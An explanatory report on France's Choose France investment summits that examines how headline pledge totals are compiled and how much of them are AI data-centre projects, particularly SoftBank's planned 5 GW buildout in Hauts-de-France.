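# Choose France 2026: what the €93 billion in investment pledges consisted of, and what has followed

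## The Choose France summit and how its totals are counted, 2018 to 2024

Choose France is an annual summit where the French president hosts the heads of foreign companies, and those companies announce what they plan to invest in the country. The ninth edition, at Versailles on 1 June 2026, brought 71 announcements worth €93 billion by the government's count, more than the eight earlier editions combined. How much of that money was for artificial intelligence, and how much was a single plan by the Japanese group SoftBank, depends partly on what the government includes in its total. The smaller totals of the earlier summits are easier to break down.

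### Origin and workings

Emmanuel Macron launched the summit in January 2018, eight months into his presidency. Some 140 company heads, from firms such as Toyota, Coca-Cola, Google and Facebook, came to Versailles on the eve of the World Economic Forum in Davos. Several announced large investments, though most of these were already in the works, according to NDTV's *French President Hosts 140 CEOs In Pre-Davos Charm Offensive*. At later editions too, an announcement shows that a company has a plan and is willing to publicise it, but not whether the summit influenced the decision.

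The format has changed little since. Ministers and the president explain French reforms to investors, such as the cut in corporate tax from 33% to 25% over five years, and foreign executives hold more than 400 one-to-one meetings with the president, ministers and French business leaders. Business France, the state agency that seeks out foreign investors, does most of the preparation. Its *Choose France 2024* (2024) describes how the agency's teams organise the meetings and select the projects for announcement. The list of pledges is therefore a selection made by an agency whose job is to promote France.

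A pledge here is a company's public statement that it intends to invest. The company may not have made a final decision and has usually not yet spent the money.

### The yearly totals

The government publishes one headline total for each summit. The totals below come from *9th Summit* (2026), Business France's press kit for that year's edition.

| Summit | Announcements | Headline total |
|---|---|---|
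| 2018 | 11 | €2.1 billion |
| 2019 | 10 | €0.6 billion |
| 2020 | 16 | €1.8 billion |
| 2021 | 22 | €3.6 billion |
| 2022 | 35 | €10.8 billion |
| 2023 | 28 | €13 billion |
| 2024 | 56 | €15 billion |
| 2018 to 2024 | 178 | €46.9 billion |

The first four editions together came to about €8 billion, and the next three to almost five times as much. The 2025 edition alone came to €40.8 billion, from 53 announcements.

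The older figures in this series differ from those reported at the time. For the first summit, Campus France's *Choose France Summit* reported pledges of up to €3.5 billion over five years, but the series now has €2.1 billion. In January 2020 the government announced more than €8 billion, according to the trade magazine Le Moci, but the series has €1.8 billion. For 2022 the series has the higher figure, with 35 announcements and €10.8 billion, compared with fourteen companies and €6.7 billion on a second Campus France page about that year's summit.

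The French Foreign Ministry's *6e édition du Sommet* (2023), the press kit for the 2023 summit, already gives the same five revised figures for 2018 to 2022. Neither kit explains how the figures were calculated. The officials who compiled them may have dropped some items that they no longer regarded as foreign investment projects and added others that companies announced around the 2022 summit, but this is a guess. A revision from over €8 billion to €1.8 billion is large enough that the early totals are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

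Both kits also print the series under a French heading that calls the sums "montants investis" (amounts invested), although they are amounts announced. The 2023 kit's one piece of evidence about delivery is a Business France map of 88 projects from the 2018 to 2022 summits, all either complete or under way. Dividing 88 by the 94 announcements made in those years would not give a reliable success rate, because one announcement can cover several sites and "under way" can mean many things. The map also does not show how much had been spent on those projects.

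### What goes into a headline total

The press kit for the 2023 summit describes all 28 announcements and gives amounts for 19 of them. Those amounts add up to about €13.2 billion, which fits the official €13 billion. The headline total therefore seems to be the sum of the amounts the companies stated, with no adjustment for timing or for the chance that a project fails.

Because each summit's total is a simple sum, a few large projects can dominate it. In 2023, the Taiwanese battery maker ProLogium accounted for €5.2 billion, about 40% of the total, with its planned factory in Dunkirk. Newcleo, a nuclear developer based in Britain, added €3 billion, and a battery-materials venture between China's XTC and France's Orano added €1.5 billion. Together, the three made up nearly three quarters of the total. If ProLogium had announced its factory a year later, the 2023 summit would have looked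 weaker than the 2022 one, with fewer announcements and a smaller total.

The entries also cover different periods. Newcleo's €3 billion was for 2025 to 2030, so none of it was due in the year of the announcement or the year after. Spread evenly, it would come to €500 million a year. IKEA's €906 million covered 2023 to 2026, and the charging-point operator Powerdot planned to spend €140 million by 2025. Because the headline total adds these sums together regardless of timing, it is a poor guide to what France can expect in any one year.

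Some of the sums were conditional. The American drug company Pfizer promised more than €500 million over four years, and agreed to review its projects with a view to investing up to €1 billion more in 2025 and 2026. Counting that extra billion would bring the 2023 entries to about €14.2 billion, so the government appears to have left it out. This precedent is useful for 2026, because Business France's press kit lists SoftBank's plan as "up to" €75 billion, including an initial €45 billion, and the headline total depends heavily on which figure is counted.

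Nine of the 28 entries in 2023 gave no sum. Nokia's, for example, mentioned up to 500 research jobs over five to eight years, and Morgan Stanley's mentioned 200 posts in Paris. Such entries raise the number of announcements but not the total in euros. The kit gives a total of 8,000 jobs for the whole summit, yet the staffing company Manpower alone planned to recruit 15,000 agency workers on permanent contracts that year. The summit total must exclude these workers, which is reasonable because most of them would work for other employers.

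Some of the money may also be French, or may go to something other than construction. Orano is a French company, and the €1.5 billion is the total for the joint venture, with no breakdown by partner. The Italian group Sapio planned to spend €200 million on tripling its French business, partly through acquisitions, which can be good investments but do not by themselves add factories.

Companies that return to the summit with a larger version of an earlier plan also complicate the count. In 2024 the Italian steelmaker Marcegaglia announced €600 million for a plant at Fos-sur-Mer, and in 2026 it announced a further €600 million for the same site. The 2026 entry gives both the addition and the new total of about €1.2 billion. Anyone adding up several summits has to use only the addition, because the total includes the 2024 pledge.

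### Pledges, project counts and recorded flows

News coverage of Choose France tends to conflate three measures of foreign investment: the summit total, the yearly counts of investment projects, and the statistics on foreign direct investment. They can move in opposite directions even when all of them are correct.

Business France's annual count of projects, the *Bilan des investissements internationaux en France 2025*, recorded 1,878 investment decisions by foreign companies, which the companies expected to create or preserve 47,734 jobs. The agency includes any investment that creates or maintains jobs in France. It also includes some that create none, if they are worth at least €100,000 and help to keep a site going, for instance by cutting its emissions. It finds projects through press monitoring, its offices abroad and regional partners, who then cross-check each entry.

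Each decision counts as one, whatever its size, so a new discount supermarket adds as much to the total as a data centre worth several billion euros. Of the 1,878 decisions, 522 were openings of shops and other sales outlets. Since 2025, Business France has counted each opening as a separate project instead of grouping them by département. That year it also began counting all the jobs planned for a project, not only those of the first three years, so neither the project total nor the job total is directly comparable with 2024. Excluding sales outlets, the number of projects rose by 2%.

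The consulting firm EY separately counts projects across Europe, and French ministers like to cite its count because France has come first for years. EY's numbers for France are lower than Business France's. For 2022, EY found 1,259 projects, while Business France reported an average of 34 decisions a week, or nearly 1,800 over the year. Business France attributes part of the gap to categories that private consultants leave out, such as sales outlets, hotels and takeovers of failing sites. The agency argues that most of the gap comes from projects that never appeared in the press and that only a body in direct contact with investors would know about.

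Only a small share of foreign projects in France is announced at the Versailles summits. Business France counted 10,451 foreign projects from 2017 to 2023, while the six summits from 2018 to 2023 produced 122 announcements. Project counts show how broad foreign interest is and where it goes, but not how much money is involved.

Foreign direct investment figures track money that has actually moved. Central banks record this investment as part of the balance of payments, the account of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. France's central bank, the Banque de France, includes share purchases, reinvested profits, loans and trade credit between companies of the same group, and cross-border purchases of property. Some of this pays for new factories, but some of it is a parent company lending to its subsidiary for tax or treasury reasons, or one owner buying out another. If a foreign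 company borrows from a French bank to build in France, the inflow excludes that loan.

UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the UN trade and development body, puts direct investment into France at $42 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. The inflow fell by almost half in the year the summit total nearly tripled. Banque de France's *La balance des paiements et la position extérieure de la France* (2026) shows the net outflow, French investment abroad minus foreign investment in France, growing from €1.1 billion to €31.2 billion. UNCTAD's figures suggest that a bit more than half of that change came from the weaker inflow, and the rest from French companies investing more abroad.

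The comparison shows that the summit total is not money that arrived in France that year, but it does not show that the 2025 pledges were empty. Companies that promise a data centre in May have spent very little on it by December. UNCTAD keeps announced projects separate from recorded flows because announcements estimate future spending and don't record payments made that year. It also cautions that one-off deals and transfers inside company groups can change a country's yearly figure a lot without any change in real activity, so the drop to $22 billion is weak evidence about factories too.

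Even careful coverage invites readers to compare the pledges with annual inflows. Prakash (2024), in *France bags $16 billion investment boost from Microsoft, Pfizer and others*, gave an idea of scale by setting the €15 billion from the 2024 summit beside an inflow of $36.4 billion in 2022, although the first figure covers several years of intentions and the second covers one year of transactions. A fairer test of the pledges would be to check whether the company behind each project has a site, a permit, a power connection and financing.

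### Data centres, megawatts and gigawatts

AI was a minor part of the early summits. In 2018 Facebook pledged an extra €10 million up to 2022 for its AI research centre in Paris, enough to expand from 30 researchers to 60, according to Campus France's *Choose France*. In 2023 the only entry that mentioned AI was a research centre of the American software company Palantir, listed with 30 jobs but no investment amount. In 2024 Microsoft pledged €4 billion, more than a quarter of that year's total, to expand its data centres around Paris and Marseille and to open a new site near Mulhouse.

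A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process information for users elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of the computers hold specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run finished models for customers. Training a single model can occupy thousands of chips for months. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the site needs a large cooling system, which also uses electricity.

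Companies describe these projects in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), with 1,000 MW to the gigawatt, because the power supply limits how much computing a site can do. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. An AI chip with its share of networking and cooling needs a kilowatt or more, often two or three, so a 1 GW site can run several hundred thousand of them. One French nuclear reactor produces roughly a gigawatt. A gigawatt measures the rate at which a site uses electricity, and a site that drew a full gigawatt all year would consume 8.76 terawatt-hours.

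The 2026 data-centre pledges vary widely in euros per megawatt. Phoenix Group of the United Arab Emirates plans a first campus of 18 MW near Lyon for a little over €100 million, or about €6 million per megawatt. The cloud company Nebius is targeting 240 MW in Béthune for more than €8 billion, or about €33 million per megawatt. The Nebius sum probably includes the chips, which cost far more than the building, cabling and cooling, while Phoenix's covers mainly the campus. If so, pledges for two data centres of the same capacity can differ several times over in value.

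The number of jobs a project promises doesn't depend very closely on its investment or its power capacity. Nebius expects around 120 jobs at Béthune, while ProLogium promised 3,000 at its battery factory for a smaller investment.

Some developers give megawatt figures for the computers alone, others for the supply to the whole site, and many give a target that they hope to reach in stages. The firmest figure is usually the capacity that the grid operator has agreed to connect. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network, has an accelerated procedure for a few very large sites and initially allots each of them 700 MW or 1,000 MW.

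## The AI summit and Choose France in 2025

AI made up little of the Choose France totals before 2024. That year, AI and data centres accounted for about €7 billion of the €15 billion pledged, according to the French Foreign Ministry's press kit for the 2025 summit, *8e édition du Sommet Choose France* (2025). At the 2025 summit, four data-centre entries alone came to about €26 billion of the €40.8 billion total. Companies had first announced most of that €26 billion in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

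### The €109 billion

The AI Action Summit was mainly a diplomatic meeting, hosted by France and co-chaired by India. On 10 February, Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, from both French and foreign companies. In his speech, published by the government as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said only that the money would come in "the years to come". He also said the sum matched recent American announcements, after adjusting for the size of the two markets.

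Business France's brochure for the AI summit describes fourteen plans and gives amounts for twelve of them, which is enough to check the total.

| Investor | Amount |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | up to €50 billion |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion |
| Fluidstack (UK) | €10 billion |
| Amazon (US) | €6 billion |
| Digital Realty (US) | about €6 billion |
| Apollo (US) | up to €5 billion |
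| evroc (Sweden) | up to €4 billion |
| Prologis (US) | over €3.5 billion |
| Iliad (France) | over €3 billion |
| Equinix (US) | over €0.6 billion |
| Sesterce (France) | €0.4 billion |
| Telehouse (Japan) | €0.4 billion |
| **Sum** | **about €109 billion** |

The sum reaches €109 billion only if the Emirati campus costs the full €50 billion. Four days before the speech, the French presidency had put the campus's cost at €30 to 50 billion, as Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) reported. At €30 billion, the sum would be €89 billion.

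Some of the money was also old. Amazon's €6 billion plan runs to 2031 and includes more than €1.2 billion that the company had already announced at Choose France in 2024. Digital Realty, which owns and rents out data centres, counted over €5 billion for a building programme that began in 2020. Its new contribution was a possible further €1 billion, and Stargardter's list of the pledges for Reuters also put the company's total at up to €6 billion. The overall total falls to about €78 billion if the campus is counted at €30 billion and Amazon's plan and Digital Realty's existing programme are left out. That figure still includes €5 billion that the investment firm Apollo was only "prepared" to lend to energy projects.

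Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, made the largest pledge by a single company, at €20 billion. It planned to spend up to €15 billion on data centres through Data4, a Paris developer it owns, and the other €5 billion on related infrastructure such as power generation (Brookfield, 2025). Data4 already had plans for more than 500 MW in France and aimed to triple that by 2030.

The Emirati plan started as an agreement between two governments for a campus of up to 1 GW. Its investor is MGX, an Emirati fund for AI and other advanced technology. The campus would cost €30 to 50 million per megawatt, compared with about €9 million for the 400 MW that Prologis, a warehouse owner, planned near Paris. As with the 2026 pledges, the higher price probably includes the chips. The combined total in euros is therefore a poor measure of how much computing France would get.

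### What France offered

Macron's pitch to investors relied heavily on electricity. Playing on Donald Trump's slogan about drilling for oil, he told them that in France they could just "plug, baby, plug".

He also offered them land. The government had identified 35 suitable sites covering more than 1,200 hectares, with at least 16 available immediately and 9 more by 2028. By May 2025 the list had grown to 65, but 33 of those could take no more than 50 MW. The February brochure had counted 15 sites that would eventually reach 750 MW, whereas in May only ten suited projects above 250 MW. Developers may have taken some of the large sites between February and May, or the first estimates may have been too high. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, also offered its own land with a grid connection, which it expected to save developers several years.

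Macron promised a "Notre-Dame approach" to permits, with a fixed deadline, lighter procedures and one person in charge. The name refers to the cathedral, which France had reopened five years after its fire. In practice, the approach depended on a bill to let large data centres become projects of major national interest (PINM), a status that eases planning, grid and species-protection procedures. The government also wanted to exempt data centres from the national public debate procedure and remove one level of appeal in court, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months. It hoped parliament would adopt the bill by summer 2025, but parliament only finished with it on 26 May 2026, six days before that year's Choose France.

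A state task force helped investors find sites and deal with government agencies. It brings together Business France, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the grid operator RTE, whose fast-track connection was part of the offer to investors.

The government was more specific about price than about speed. EDF was aiming for an average of about €70 per megawatt-hour for power from its existing nuclear plants over the next 15 years, before taxes and network charges. Large data centres that met environmental conditions could get €10.50 per megawatt-hour off their electricity tax, and steady users on the high-voltage grid could get a further €5.70 off the network charge. For a site drawing 1 GW all year, the two reductions would be worth about €140 million a year, compared with roughly €610 million for the electricity itself.

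### How far the electricity surplus goes

France has a large electricity surplus. Its net exports (sales abroad minus purchases) reached a record 92 TWh in 2025, up from 89 TWh in 2024, according to RTE's *2025 Annual Electricity Review* (2026). Enerdata's *RTE reports annual 2025 balance* puts France's 2025 production at 547.5 TWh, of which 521.1 TWh, or just over 95%, was low-carbon, mostly nuclear.

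RTE adds that France exported electricity almost continuously during the year. This matters because data centres run day and night and could not rely on a surplus available only on sunny afternoons. The exports earned €5.4 billion, or about €58 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre in France pays close to EDF's €70, selling it the power earns more than exporting it.

Data centres on the scale planned in 2025 would fit within this surplus. That year the government counted 5 GW of data-centre capacity in the process of connecting to the grid. Running at full power all year, it would use about 44 TWh, a little under half of 2025 electricity exports.

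The newer plans are harder to judge because Business France's 2026 press kit has two figures for the power that data-centre developers had secured, 6 GW in one chapter and 15 GW in another, and does not explain the difference. At full power, 6 GW would use 53 TWh a year, which the surplus would cover, but 15 GW would use 131 TWh, about 40% more than France exported in 2025. SoftBank's planned 5 GW alone would use 44 TWh. Actual consumption would be lower, since operators fill their sites over several years and seldom draw all the power they reserve. Even at 60% of capacity, 15 GW would use 79 TWh, most of the surplus.

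Other users will want the same electricity. RTE's *La consommation d'électricité* (2025) puts French demand at about 450 TWh a year, compared with 475 to 480 TWh in the 2010s. This drop accounts for between a quarter and a third of the surplus, and weak industry is one of its causes. That part of the surplus will shrink if the factories announced at Choose France get built and households switch to electric cars and heating, as the government wants. RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2025) projects that total consumption will rise by 135 TWh in ten years if France decarbonises quickly.

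Enerdata's *RTE warns of prolonged power overcapacity in France through 2028* reported that RTE expected the overcapacity to last until 2027 or 2028, but the fast-track sites are due to connect in 2028 and 2029. The government expects production to keep growing by 2% a year. That would add about 120 TWh over a decade and, together with today's exports, would more than cover RTE's 135 TWh. But this is a forecast, and RTE's earlier forecasts of rising demand have been wrong. In 2023 it thought consumption might start to climb by 2025, but consumption stayed flat. On present figures, France has enough electricity for the 2025 projects and probably for a good part of the 2026 ones, but not for all of them at once.

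Supporters of the plans also argue that moving computing to France would cut emissions. Producing a kilowatt-hour in France emitted about 21 grams of CO₂ equivalent in 2024, against an EU average of 292 grams the year before. The Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group that the government set up, found that more than half of the electricity behind French digital services is consumed abroad, mostly in countries with dirtier power. The saving would be smaller than these figures suggest, because France already exports its surplus electricity, and power used by a French data centre could no longer replace gas and coal generation in neighbouring countries.

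### Choose France 2025: €20 billion, €37 billion or €40.8 billion

Choose France followed on 19 May 2025, and several totals for it have circulated since. Reuters' *Macron pushes investments amid trade war upheaval* led with Macron's figure of €20 billion in new investment. Yeni Şafak's *'Choose France' summit set to attract around $22.5B in new investment* (2025) reported that he added, in the same sentence, another €20 billion of "confirmed investments" in AI. Hours before the summit, the finance minister, Eric Lombard, put the total at €37 billion in a radio interview, made up of €20 billion in new projects and €17 billion of the €109 billion from February. The official total on the day was €40.8 billion, for 53 announcements and about 13,000 jobs.

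All of these agree on about €20 billion of new money. They differ on whether to add the pledges carried over from February, and on how much those came to. The press kit puts the carried-over part at €20.8 billion, in three investments:

- Brookfield named Cambrai, in northern France, as the first site under its €20 billion plan. It expected to spend over €10 billion there, starting with at least 300 MW and aiming for 1 GW, with work to begin in 2026.
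- MGX committed €8.5 billion to the first phase of its campus near Paris, which it hoped to open in 2028. By now it had the French state bank Bpifrance, the AI developer Mistral and the chip designer Nvidia as partners, and École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA launch joint venture* (2025) gave the eventual capacity as 1.4 GW, up from 1 GW in February.
- Digital Realty put €2.3 billion into two projects. It had started building in Marseille and had a permit for a campus at Dugny, outside Paris.

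The May announcements added detail to these pledges. In February, Brookfield had pledged a sum without naming a site, and the Emirati campus was given a cost range spanning €20 billion. Three months later, both projects had a first stage with a stated cost, and Digital Realty had begun construction. But adding €109 billion and €40.8 billion to get €150 billion counts €20.8 billion twice, because both totals include it.

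Part of the "new" €20 billion had also been announced before. That figure includes €6.4 billion from Prologis, of which about €5.4 billion was for four data-centre projects with a combined 584 MW. Prologis had already announced over €3.5 billion in February, and both entries refer to the same 184 MW of secured capacity in France, so the May plan looks like a larger version of the earlier one. Subtracting the February amount leaves about €16.5 billion in new pledges for 2025.

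Not all of it was for building things in France, either. The amounts the kit gives for the new projects add up to roughly €16 billion, which leaves nearly €4 billion unexplained. The most likely explanation is MSC Cruises' order for two ships from the Saint-Nazaire yard, which the kit lists without a price. Two large cruise ships could cost about that much, but the order is closer to an export sale than to foreign investment. Another €600 million was for an Abu Dhabi fund's minority stake in a European campsite company.

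With Prologis included, data centres made up about €26 billion of the €40.8 billion, or nearly two thirds. Everything else came to less than €15 billion, not much more than the 2023 total of €13 billion. Almost all of the growth in the headline total since then came from data centres.

### 2026 against the earlier years

The €93 billion announced in 2026 is about 2.3 times the official 2025 total of €40.8 billion, and about 4.7 times the €20 billion of pledges that were new in 2025. The first ratio is fairer because it compares two official totals. A fair comparison with the €20 billion would need a 2026 total that excludes earlier pledges, such as those in Brookfield's enlarged plan.

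On 1 June 2026, Macron told the summit that its €93 billion surpassed the €87 billion of the previous eight years combined, according to Euractiv's *Macron announces 93 bn euros in 'Choose France' investments* (2026). Business France's press kit gives €88 billion for those years. The yearly figures add up to €87.7 billion, so Macron apparently dropped the decimal while the agency rounded up. His claim is correct by the official figures.

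The margin is only €5.3 billion, though, and it depends on one company, SoftBank, whose plan Macron counted at €45 billion. Without that plan, the 2026 total would be €48 billion, still a record for a single summit but only about 18% above 2025.

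## SoftBank's plan, announced on 30 May 2026

SoftBank Group is a Tokyo investment company that Masayoshi Son founded in 1981 and still runs. It owns stakes in telecoms, internet, robotics and clean-energy businesses, controls the chip designer Arm, and backs younger technology companies through its Vision Funds. Much of its recent investment has been in AI. Berthelot (2026), in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*, reported that the group had committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a stake of about 13%. SoftBank is also working with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX on Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres in the US. MGX is also behind the campus near Paris.

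The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the French plan SoftBank's first big investment in AI data centres in Europe. The plan grew out of personal contact between Son and Macron, who met when Macron visited Japan in 2026. According to Berthelot, Son was intrigued that a head of state had approached him directly, and he raised the possibility of investing up to $100 billion (about €86 billion at the time). The plan SoftBank published on 30 May, two days before the Versailles summit, was somewhat smaller.

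### What SoftBank committed to

In its main release, SoftBank Group (2026) committed to developing and operating 5 GW of AI data-centre capacity in France, "representing an investment of up to €75 billion". In the first phase, it plans to invest €45 billion in 3.1 GW of capacity in Hauts-de-France by 2031, at Bosquel, Bouchain and Loon-Plage, near Dunkirk. That leaves up to €30 billion for the other 1.9 GW, which SoftBank said it would develop at additional sites across France. It gave no date for these sites and, as TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* (2026) pointed out, did not name the locations.

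SoftBank worded the €45 billion more firmly than the €75 billion. It called the €45 billion an "initial" investment "to deliver" a stated capacity, whereas the €75 billion is an "up to" figure that includes the €45 billion. SoftBank could therefore spend much less than €75 billion without contradicting its announcement, though it would then have to build the remaining capacity more cheaply or give up on 5 GW. The 5 GW has no deadline, so SoftBank could put it off for years before anyone could say it had failed. The first phase is easier to check because 3.1 GW is due to be ready at the three sites in 2031.

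Son was more definite in an interview with the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche. According to a summary in Particle.news' *SoftBank Commits €45 Billion to Build AI Data Centres in Northern France*, he called the €45 billion commitment firm and said SoftBank would spend it over five years, an average of €9 billion a year. The summary also gave 2028 as the earliest start date for some sites.

Neither sum appears to bind SoftBank legally, even if described as "firm" in an interview. The company's release ends with the usual notice that forward-looking statements carry risks and that results may differ materially. The €45 billion is best read as a plan with places and a date, and the further €30 billion as an ambition.

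In its main release, SoftBank presented only the first phase as part of Choose France 2026, which fits Macron's decision to count €45 billion. In a second release the same day, about Bosquel, SoftBank Group (2026) wrote that it had announced the whole 5 GW commitment as part of the summit. The difference may only be loose drafting, but it helps to explain why both €45 billion and €75 billion have circulated as the size of SoftBank's pledge.

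The three sites in SoftBank's first phase would average just over 1 GW each. According to Techzine, many of the big data-centre campuses now operating have a few hundred megawatts of connected power. If the first site opens in 2028, SoftBank will need to add almost 0.8 GW a year through 2031, more than the 584 MW that Prologis pledged at the 2025 summit for four projects combined.

### The three sites

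SoftBank had progressed much further at some of the sites than at others when it announced the plan.

| Site | Capacity | Partner | Position on 30 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon-Plage, near Dunkirk | about 1.7 GW | Schneider Electric, for equipment | Port and city support the project; no land agreement announced |
| Bosquel, Somme | 1 GW | Sesterce, in a joint venture | Joint venture selected after a local call for projects |
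| Bouchain, Nord | 0.4 GW | EDF, as landowner | Preferred bidder; no lease signed |

The capacity given for Loon-Plage is SoftBank's published total minus its figure for Bosquel and EDF's figure for Bouchain. By this calculation, Loon-Plage is the largest of the three sites, with more than half of the first phase's capacity, though SoftBank disclosed the least about it. In SoftBank's release, the head of the port and the mayor of Dunkirk welcomed the project and credited work by the port, Business France and local bodies, but did not say on what terms SoftBank would get the land. They also mentioned a separate tender, which was still open, for a data centre at the port's Western Harbour.

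The split between the sites may have changed since. 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a one-line wire item from November, reported that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France. The item didn't name the site, and 1.3 GW matches none of the three capacities in the table. The project could be a first stage at Loon-Plage, but that is a guess.

SoftBank's partner at Bosquel is Sesterce, a French company founded in 2018 that builds and runs clusters of AI chips. At the AI summit in February 2025, Sesterce pledged €0.4 billion, one of the smallest pledges made there. It now has a minority share in a campus that would cost about €14.5 billion if SoftBank's first-phase money were divided in proportion to capacity. The partners have not published the exact size of Sesterce's share or how much of the cost it will pay.

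The joint venture came through a call for expressions of interest launched by the local federation of municipalities, Somme Sud-Ouest. The prefect of the Somme said state officials helped assess the proposals. The partners offered the area a community centre on the campus and a €10 million endowment fund, to be managed jointly with the region, to promote the use of AI in local businesses, schools and universities. The fund would equal less than a thousandth of the campus's likely cost.

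### Bouchain and the meaning of "preferred bidder"

Bouchain is the smallest site, but its legal position is the clearest because EDF described the remaining steps. EDF invited proposals for the land of its former thermal power station there, then named SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1" to design, build and operate a 400 MW data centre under a construction lease.

Under a French construction lease, the tenant rents land for 18 to 99 years and agrees to build on it. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the buildings pass to the landowner when the lease ends. SoftBank would therefore own the data centre during the lease, while EDF would keep the land and would probably get the buildings afterwards.

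A preferred bidder has won the selection and can negotiate the contract, but doesn't yet have that lease. SoftBank must first carry out technical, environmental and administrative studies of the site. The two companies are to sign a preliminary lease during this work, and the final lease only once SoftBank has the necessary permits. At the time of the announcement, the studies could still show that the site was unsuitable or too expensive, the authorities could refuse a permit, and the companies could fail to agree on terms.

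EDF did not disclose the rent, the length of the lease, or what either company would owe if it withdrew. It also did not announce a contract to supply the site with electricity, although it presented competitive, low-carbon power as one of the attractions. The "No. 1" suggests that EDF ranked the bidders and has at least one other in reserve, in which case the site could still get a data centre if SoftBank dropped out.

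Such a failure would cost SoftBank about 13% of its first-phase capacity. At the plan's average price, that is a little under €6 billion.

EDF has its own reasons to want the project to go ahead, since its old power-station sites have strong grid connections but no longer have plants to use them. EDF is also developing a data centre with the operator Opcore on its former site at Montereau, south-east of Paris, with the first opening scheduled for 2027. By November 2026, EDF was setting up a unit to earn money from its unused land, starting with former fossil-fuel power stations, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026).

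### SB Energy and Schneider Electric

SoftBank intends to develop the French projects with SB Energy, an American developer of power plants and data centres that it backs, and with "other strategic partners". Such a developer secures the land, power and permits, then hires builders. SoftBank has not explained how SB Energy would divide that work with Sesterce at Bosquel, or who would run the finished sites. SB Energy's experience is mainly American, so the local partners may be important in handling French planning rules and the grid.

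SoftBank and Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, plan two factories at the port of Dunkirk. SoftBank would run one, to make enclosures, the housings for data-centre equipment. Schneider would run the other, to assemble power modules, which are prefabricated units that distribute electricity to the computers and keep it steady. SoftBank is also to contribute its robotics and automation technology, and Schneider its network of local suppliers.

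Prefabricated modules are meant to speed up construction. On a conventional site, electricians install and connect much of this equipment inside the finished building. With modules, factory workers can do much of the job while other crews are still laying foundations, and then repeat the same design many times. That suits a plan to add several gigawatts in a few years, but the factories have to be running early, and SoftBank gave no opening date for either.

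The partnership's factories could later supply other customers, a benefit France wouldn't get from a data centre alone. Business France emphasises the Schneider factory in its press kit for this reason, as evidence that the country is also building up an equipment industry. But the factories depend on the data centres for their first orders, so if SoftBank delays its sites, Schneider will have less reason to invest at Dunkirk.

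Neither company has published a cost for the factories, and it isn't clear whether the €45 billion includes SoftBank's. Including it would probably not change the total much, since a factory for housings should cost a small fraction of what a gigawatt-scale data centre costs.

### Who would use the computing power

SoftBank expects demand from AI companies, cloud providers, other businesses, public institutions and research organisations. It named no customers in either release, and gave no prices or terms of access.

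OpenAI is an obvious candidate to rent the capacity. SoftBank is an investor in OpenAI and a customer of its technology, as Techzine noted, and is already helping to build data centres for it in the US. But SoftBank has not said that OpenAI will use the French sites. Berthelot suggested that new data centres could give the group AI revenue from sources other than ChatGPT. Renting all of the French capacity to OpenAI would do little to achieve this, so SoftBank has a reason to look for other tenants too.

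SoftBank and Sesterce seem to expect the Bosquel campus to run models for European customers, perhaps alongside some training. In the Bosquel release, they emphasised that the campus would be close to Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt and could serve customers there with low latency, meaning a short delay between a request and the response. Latency matters when people are waiting for a finished model's answers, but much less during training.

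SoftBank presents the plan as support for European technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Whether it would reduce that dependence depends partly on who the tenants are. The computers would be in France and use French electricity, and French public bodies could rent some of them. But the majority owner would be Japanese, and the main users could be American. European AI developers would gain directly only if they could get enough of the capacity at a price they can afford, and SoftBank has not reserved a share for them.

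A large customer with a long contract would also make it easier for SoftBank to borrow for construction. Without one, the company would have to build at its own risk or wait until it found tenants.

### What a gigawatt costs

The whole plan comes to exactly €15 billion per gigawatt (75 divided by 5), so SoftBank more likely multiplied 5 GW by a round price than added up the budgets of individual projects. It had not chosen the further sites, so it could hardly have budgeted for them in detail. The first phase works out at €14.5 billion per gigawatt (45 divided by 3.1), and the further sites at up to €15.8 billion (30 divided by 1.9). The increase of about 9% could allow for inflation, as SoftBank would build those sites later.

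Several other companies have published both a cost and a capacity for recent French projects. Business France's press kit lists the pledges of Nebius, Phoenix and the data-centre operator Verne, whose partner is the French investment firm Ardian. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* describes a €5 billion campus of four data centres that Data4, the Brookfield subsidiary, is planning at Escaudain, also in Hauts-de-France. In July 2026, after the summit, the telecoms company Orange and the New Zealand investor Morrison announced a €3 billion plan for 400 MW, as Bada (2026) reported in *Orange et Morrison lancent un data center souverain en France*. The table also includes SoftBank's project in Ohio, with dollars converted at the rate of late May 2026.

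| Project | Stated cost | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Ohio | $500 billion | 10 GW | about €43 billion |
| Nebius, Béthune | over €8 billion | 0.24 GW | about €33 billion |
| SoftBank, further French sites | up to €30 billion | 1.9 GW | up to €15.8 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | up to €5 billion | 0.5 GW | up to €10 billion |
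| Phoenix, France | up to €4 billion | about 0.5 GW | about €8 billion |
| Orange and Morrison | €3 billion | 0.4 GW | €7.5 billion |
| Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion | 0.7 GW | about €7 billion |

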